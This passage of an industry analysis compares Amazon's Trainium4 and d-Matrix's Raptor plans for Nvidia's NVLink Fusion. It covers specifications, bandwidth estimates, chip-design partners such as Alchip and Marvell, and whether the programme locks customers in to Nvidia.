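Amazon has its own equivalents of most of Nvidia's parts. Graviton is its line of Arm-based CPUs. The Elastic Fabric Adapter (EFA), its network interface for AI clusters, does the same job as ConnectX. The Nitro System, a set of cards and software that runs networking, storage and security outside the host CPU, does most of what BlueField does.

| Part | AWS, for Trainium4 | d-Matrix, for Raptor |
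|---|---|---|
| XPU | Amazon's own | d-Matrix's own |
| Scale-up network | Sixth-generation NVLink | NVLink |
| Rack | MGX | MGX |
| Host CPU | Graviton | Nvidia Vera |
| NIC | Elastic Fabric Adapter | Nvidia ConnectX-9 |
| DPU | Nitro | Nvidia BlueField-4 |
| Scale-out network | Amazon's EFA network | Nvidia Spectrum-X |
| Target date | Second half of 2027 | End of 2027, for a domain of 144 |

These are plans, and neither company has shown a working system. Trainium4 is the first Trainium chip due to have NVLink, though a statement from Amazon in August 2026 could suggest that it already rents out such chips. In a list of things customers can use today, Amazon wrote that all its GPU and Trainium servers, "including those using NVLink Fusion", are built on Nitro and connected through EFA.

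Amazon has a practical reason to keep its own network, since it rents many kinds of server to the public and wants them all to have the same security system and management tools. Its Nvidia GPU servers use that network too. Haranas (2026) reports in *AWS re:Invent CEO Keynote* that the Vera Rubin systems AWS launched on 1 December 2026 use EFA on a new seventh-generation Nitro card. The card carries up to 1.6 terabits per second, as much as the two ConnectX-9 chips that serve each GPU in Nvidia's own design. If Amazon gives each Trainium4 one of these cards, the chip will match that rated speed without ConnectX. Amazon has not announced how many cards each chip will get.

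Vera is also coming to AWS, but Amazon describes it as an extra option for running AI agents and has not named it as a host for Trainium.

d-Matrix has no cloud business on Amazon's scale. To avoid Nvidia's parts, it would have to choose a CPU, a network card and a DPU from other suppliers, make them work with Raptor and then persuade each buyer to accept the combination. Many of its potential customers already run Nvidia racks. Sid Sheth, the company's chief executive, told reporters that capital, time and energy are finite, and that NVLink Fusion lets d-Matrix put its XPUs into a liquid-cooled design that is already widely deployed.

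### Will Trainium4 still use NVLink?

Amazon gave new figures for Trainium4 at re:Invent, its annual cloud conference, in the first week of December 2026. Matt Garman, the chief executive of AWS, said it would have ten times the 4-bit computing speed of Trainium3, five times the memory bandwidth, twice the memory and twice the power efficiency. He expects Trainium4 UltraServers, Amazon's name for servers joined by a scale-up network, to start reaching production in the second half of 2027.

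A year earlier, the targets were six times the computing speed and four times the memory bandwidth, according to *AWS年终技术演讲炸场！自研AI芯片性能飙10倍，智能体重构云计算底座* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 智东西. AWS attributes much of the higher computing target to AI agents that ran hundreds of power-saving experiments on the chip's circuits in parallel. The agents made one important training circuit 30 per cent more energy-efficient in less than a week.

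Patel, Nishball and Chu (2025), in *AWS Trainium3 Deep Dive*, a study for SemiAnalysis, give the Trainium3 specifications needed to turn some of these ratios into absolute numbers. Trainium3 has 144 gigabytes of HBM in four stacks, and each data line runs at 9.6 gigabits per second. With the usual 1,024 lines per stack, that gives about 4.9 terabytes per second:

- memory: 2 × 144 GB = 288 GB,
- memory bandwidth: 5 × 4.9 TB/s = about 25 TB/s.

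Both are close to the figures for Nvidia's current GPUs. The tenfold increase in computing speed comes partly from number formats. Patel and colleagues point out that Trainium3 handles 4-bit numbers no faster than 8-bit ones. If Trainium4 handles 4-bit numbers twice as fast as 8-bit ones, as many recent accelerators do, its 8-bit speed would rise about fivefold.

Amazon's figures for the scale-up network are harder to reconcile with NVLink. Garman did not mention NVLink in the remarks on Trainium4 that Haranas reports. According to 智东西, Trainium4 has twice the bandwidth of Trainium3 on NeuronLink, Amazon's own scale-up network, and a domain can contain up to 1,152 chips. Trainium3 uses 144 PCIe lanes for this network at 64 gigabits per second each:

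- Trainium3: 144 × 64 Gb/s = 9,216 Gb/s, or about 1.15 TB/s each way,
- Trainium4 at twice that rate: about 2.3 TB/s each way,
- sixth-generation NVLink: 1.8 TB/s each way, on Nvidia's higher figure.

The new target is therefore over a quarter higher than one NVLink Fusion connection can provide, which suggests that Amazon was describing a version with a different network. The name NeuronLink doesn't show which network Amazon meant, since Amazon uses it for the whole scale-up network and has planned several kinds of switch for it within a single Trainium generation. Amazon could presumably use the same name for a network built from Nvidia's switches.

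The size of the domain is ambiguous too, because Nvidia also plans NVLink domains of up to 1,152 chips. The match could be a coincidence, since Amazon already joins 144 chips in a Trainium3 UltraServer, and eight groups of that size make 1,152.

Patel and colleagues expected Amazon to develop two versions of Trainium4, one using UALink and the other using NVLink, which would fit both sets of announcements. They thought the NVLink version could use active copper cables between racks to build domains of 144 chips or more. If they are right, the December figures may describe the UALink version, and the late 2027 target may not apply to the NVLink one. They expected the NVLink version to take longer because the chiplet needs extra integration and testing, and most of the Nvidia engineers with the right skills would be busy with Nvidia's own new rack.

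The two-version plan is an analysts' estimate from December 2025, and Amazon has not confirmed it. In the latest direct statement about NVLink, from August 2026, Nvidia wrote that Amazon's chip unit, Annapurna Labs, would support NVLink Fusion "starting with Trainium4". Amazon's own post that month refers more loosely to "next-generation Trainium chips". Neither company has announced a cancellation, so the NVLink plan probably still stands, but Amazon has not disclosed how many Trainium4 chips will use NVLink.

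### Who helps Amazon design the chip?

Alchip, a Taiwanese company that designs chips for others, is likely to do the work on Trainium4 that Marvell offers NVLink Fusion customers. Patel and colleagues estimate that Alchip leads the physical design of both Trainium4 versions. Annapurna Labs designs the architecture and logic.

Marvell had this role before. It designed Trainium2 but lost the competition for Trainium3 to Alchip because of poor execution, according to Patel and colleagues. They say development took far too long, and Marvell had so much trouble designing the interposer that Alchip had to help produce one that worked. They think Trainium3 may still contain some interface circuits from Marvell's earlier design, though too few to matter much. The analysts do not name their sources for these criticisms.

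The account is also a little hard to reconcile with Marvell's own statements. Trainium3 is a 3-nanometre chip, and in the same month Marvell reported orders for a 3-nanometre XPU from an unnamed cloud company. Either that customer was not Amazon, or Marvell kept more of Amazon's work than SemiAnalysis believed.

Marvell's rejected design for Trainium3 put the input and output circuits on a separate chiplet, but Amazon chose to keep them on the same silicon as the computing circuits. NVLink Fusion requires a separate chiplet for the NVLink connection, so a Trainium4 with NVLink would be closer to the layout Marvell proposed.

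Amazon also limits how much its design partners can earn. According to Patel and colleagues, Trainium3 has two sets of manufacturing masks. Alchip owns one and buys the components for the chips made with it, while Annapurna owns the other, buys its components directly and gets most of the volume. Patel and colleagues say Trainium's design partners have much less profit to share than Broadcom earns on its custom-chip contracts. Winning Trainium4 would have given Marvell a well-known customer for NVLink Fusion, but perhaps at low margins.

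Amazon is preparing to sell its Trainium chips outside its cloud. DIGITIMES's *誰與Google、聯發科爭鋒ASIC？* (2026) reports that AWS is building a business to sell Trainium in complete racks instead of as single processors, and its headline names Alchip as Amazon's partner. *The Everything Store Now Sells Annapurna Silicon* (Xie, Ahmad and Chu, 2026) reports that Amazon CEO Andy Jassy expects outside sales of Trainium3 to begin in 2027. Trainium3 does not use NVLink, so Nvidia will earn nothing from the scale-up network in those first racks.

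### Other companies offering a route to NVLink

Marvell competes with several other companies for NVLink Fusion design work. Alchip and the Taiwanese chip company MediaTek joined the programme in May 2025, when Marvell did. Nvidia's partner list of September 2026 also includes GUC, a Taiwanese design company closely tied to TSMC.

MediaTek may be Marvell's most serious rival. Nvidia has invested $3.5 billion in it, 75 per cent more than in Marvell. MediaTek is best known for phone chips, but it also helps other companies develop custom accelerators. The DIGITIMES headline lists it beside Google as a competitor to Amazon and Alchip. A customer that wants an XPU with Nvidia's chiplet could get much the same service from MediaTek as from Marvell. The two investments suggest that Nvidia wants several strong design partners.

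Rebellions, a South Korean designer of inference chips, and the telecom operator SK Telecom are pursuing another route. SK Telecom became a shareholder when Rebellions merged with SK Telecom's chip business in 2024. Their arrangement resembles d-Matrix's more than Marvell's, because Rebellions develops accelerators to sell under its own name. Neither Rebellions nor SK Telecom was on Nvidia's September list.

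### Has Marvell built an XPU for NVLink Fusion?

By early December 2026, neither Marvell nor Nvidia had named a Marvell-designed XPU for NVLink Fusion or announced samples or shipments of one. Marvell does not report revenue from the programme separately. It counts custom chips in its data-centre revenue, which could therefore include undisclosed payments for early design work on such an XPU.

It is too early to treat this as a failure. A large custom chip usually takes two to four years from first design work to volume production, so a customer that started when Marvell joined the programme in May 2025 would normally have its chip between 2027 and 2029. A customer that waited for the March 2026 partnership would probably need until at least 2028. Cloud companies also tend to keep their chip suppliers secret until they launch a product, and sometimes afterwards.

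The two adopters with published plans reveal little about Marvell's role. Nvidia's post about d-Matrix includes Marvell in the general list of partners but does not connect it with Raptor. If Trainium4 ships with NVLink and Patel and colleagues are right about Alchip, the first well-known NVLink Fusion accelerator will have come from one of Marvell's competitors. Marvell could still sell Amazon optical links or smaller chips for the same system.

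The chip for Marvell's second major XPU customer could in principle use NVLink Fusion, but Marvell has not connected the two.

### Does NVLink Fusion lock customers in?

Critics of NVLink Fusion argue that it lets Nvidia earn money from chips meant to replace its own and influence how those chips develop. Patel and colleagues, who make the commercial argument, say Nvidia has a strong reason to let Trainium4 use NVLink because doing so preserves its "system-level lock-in", meaning that a customer that stops using Nvidia's GPUs still builds its systems Nvidia's way. They expect that Nvidia offered Amazon better terms, accepting less than its usual gross margin of about 75 per cent.

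At that margin, a part that costs Nvidia $25 to make sells for $100. If Nvidia cut the price to $50, half of that would still be gross profit, on a rack that might otherwise have earned it nothing. Nobody outside the companies knows the actual price.

Nvidia described NVLink Fusion in similar terms in 2025. Harris said it would let large cloud companies standardise their entire computing fleet on Nvidia's platform, and spoke of new opportunities for innovation "with Nvidia at the center".

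Nvidia influences customers' designs through the chiplet. It offers NVLink Fusion with each generation of its own rack, so it decides when a faster link becomes available, how fast it is and how many accelerators can share it. An XPU team that needs more bandwidth than the current chiplet provides has to wait for the next one or add a second network. Nvidia probably also learns much about a customer's chip and schedule while helping to connect it, although the contracts may restrict who at Nvidia can use that knowledge.

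Nvidia replies that customers choose how much of NVLink Fusion to use, and that developing the rest of the rack for a new accelerator themselves can take years and cost billions of dollars. It says they would also have to manage dozens of suppliers and hundreds of thousands of components, any of which can delay the whole project.

Amazon's plan supports the claim about choice. Apart from the chiplets, Nvidia would supply 234 chips for the 72-XPU rack described earlier. A customer that followed Amazon's plan would need only the 36 switch chips, not the other 198 (85 per cent). Nvidia's revenue from the rack might fall by a smaller share, since the parts have different prices, but the difference from d-Matrix's plan is large.

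Amazon can do this because it spent years developing the replacements. It also has another scale-up network to fall back on. Patel and colleagues describe three successive switch designs for Trainium3, starting with a small PCIe switch that was available quickly and ending with a UALink switch. They say Amazon was the first company after Nvidia to deploy a rack in which switches connect every accelerator to every other. If Nvidia raised its prices, Amazon could make fewer NVLink systems and more of the others, and it would lose its work on the NVLink version but not the whole Trainium line.

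d-Matrix has much less room to manoeuvre. It could later swap Spectrum-X or ConnectX for another company's products, since both use standard connections, but doing so takes engineers that a start-up may not have. It has announced no second scale-up network for its new Raptor. It would depend for its most important connection on a company whose LPX racks compete for the same buyers. This doesn't make the decision a bad one. For a small company, failing to get a working rack to market may be a greater danger than paying Nvidia for parts of it.

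The lower-risk claim is therefore more convincing for d-Matrix than for Amazon. Amazon already assembles servers with robots and, according to 智东西, adds tens of thousands of AI accelerators in a typical week, so it hardly needs Nvidia to find it a manufacturer. It does benefit from using one rack design for GPUs and XPUs. Nvidia says AWS already runs MGX racks at scale with Nvidia's GPUs, so Trainium4 could go into the same sites. AWS plans to install another 2 million Nvidia GPUs in 2027 and 2028, so it will run both kinds of chip for years. That order ties Amazon to Nvidia far more closely than the chiplet does.

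No adopter has deployed an NVLink Fusion system, so it is still unknown whether the technology makes deployment faster. The schedule for Trainium4 doesn't suggest so far that it does. AWS launched its Trainium2 UltraServers in December 2024 and made Trainium3 available a year later, while Trainium4 is due 19 to 25 months after Trainium3. The longer wait may be due to a more ambitious chip and a new kind of memory, and the UALink version of Trainium4 may arrive before the NVLink Fusion version.

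The schedule also shows a disadvantage of building on another company's generation of hardware. AWS customers could rent Vera Rubin GPUs with sixth-generation NVLink from 1 December 2026. Even if the NVLink version of Trainium4 meets the target, customers will get it seven to thirteen months later, with the same generation of link. Amazon would have to win customers on the accelerator's own price and performance, since Nvidia's GPUs would have had the same network first.
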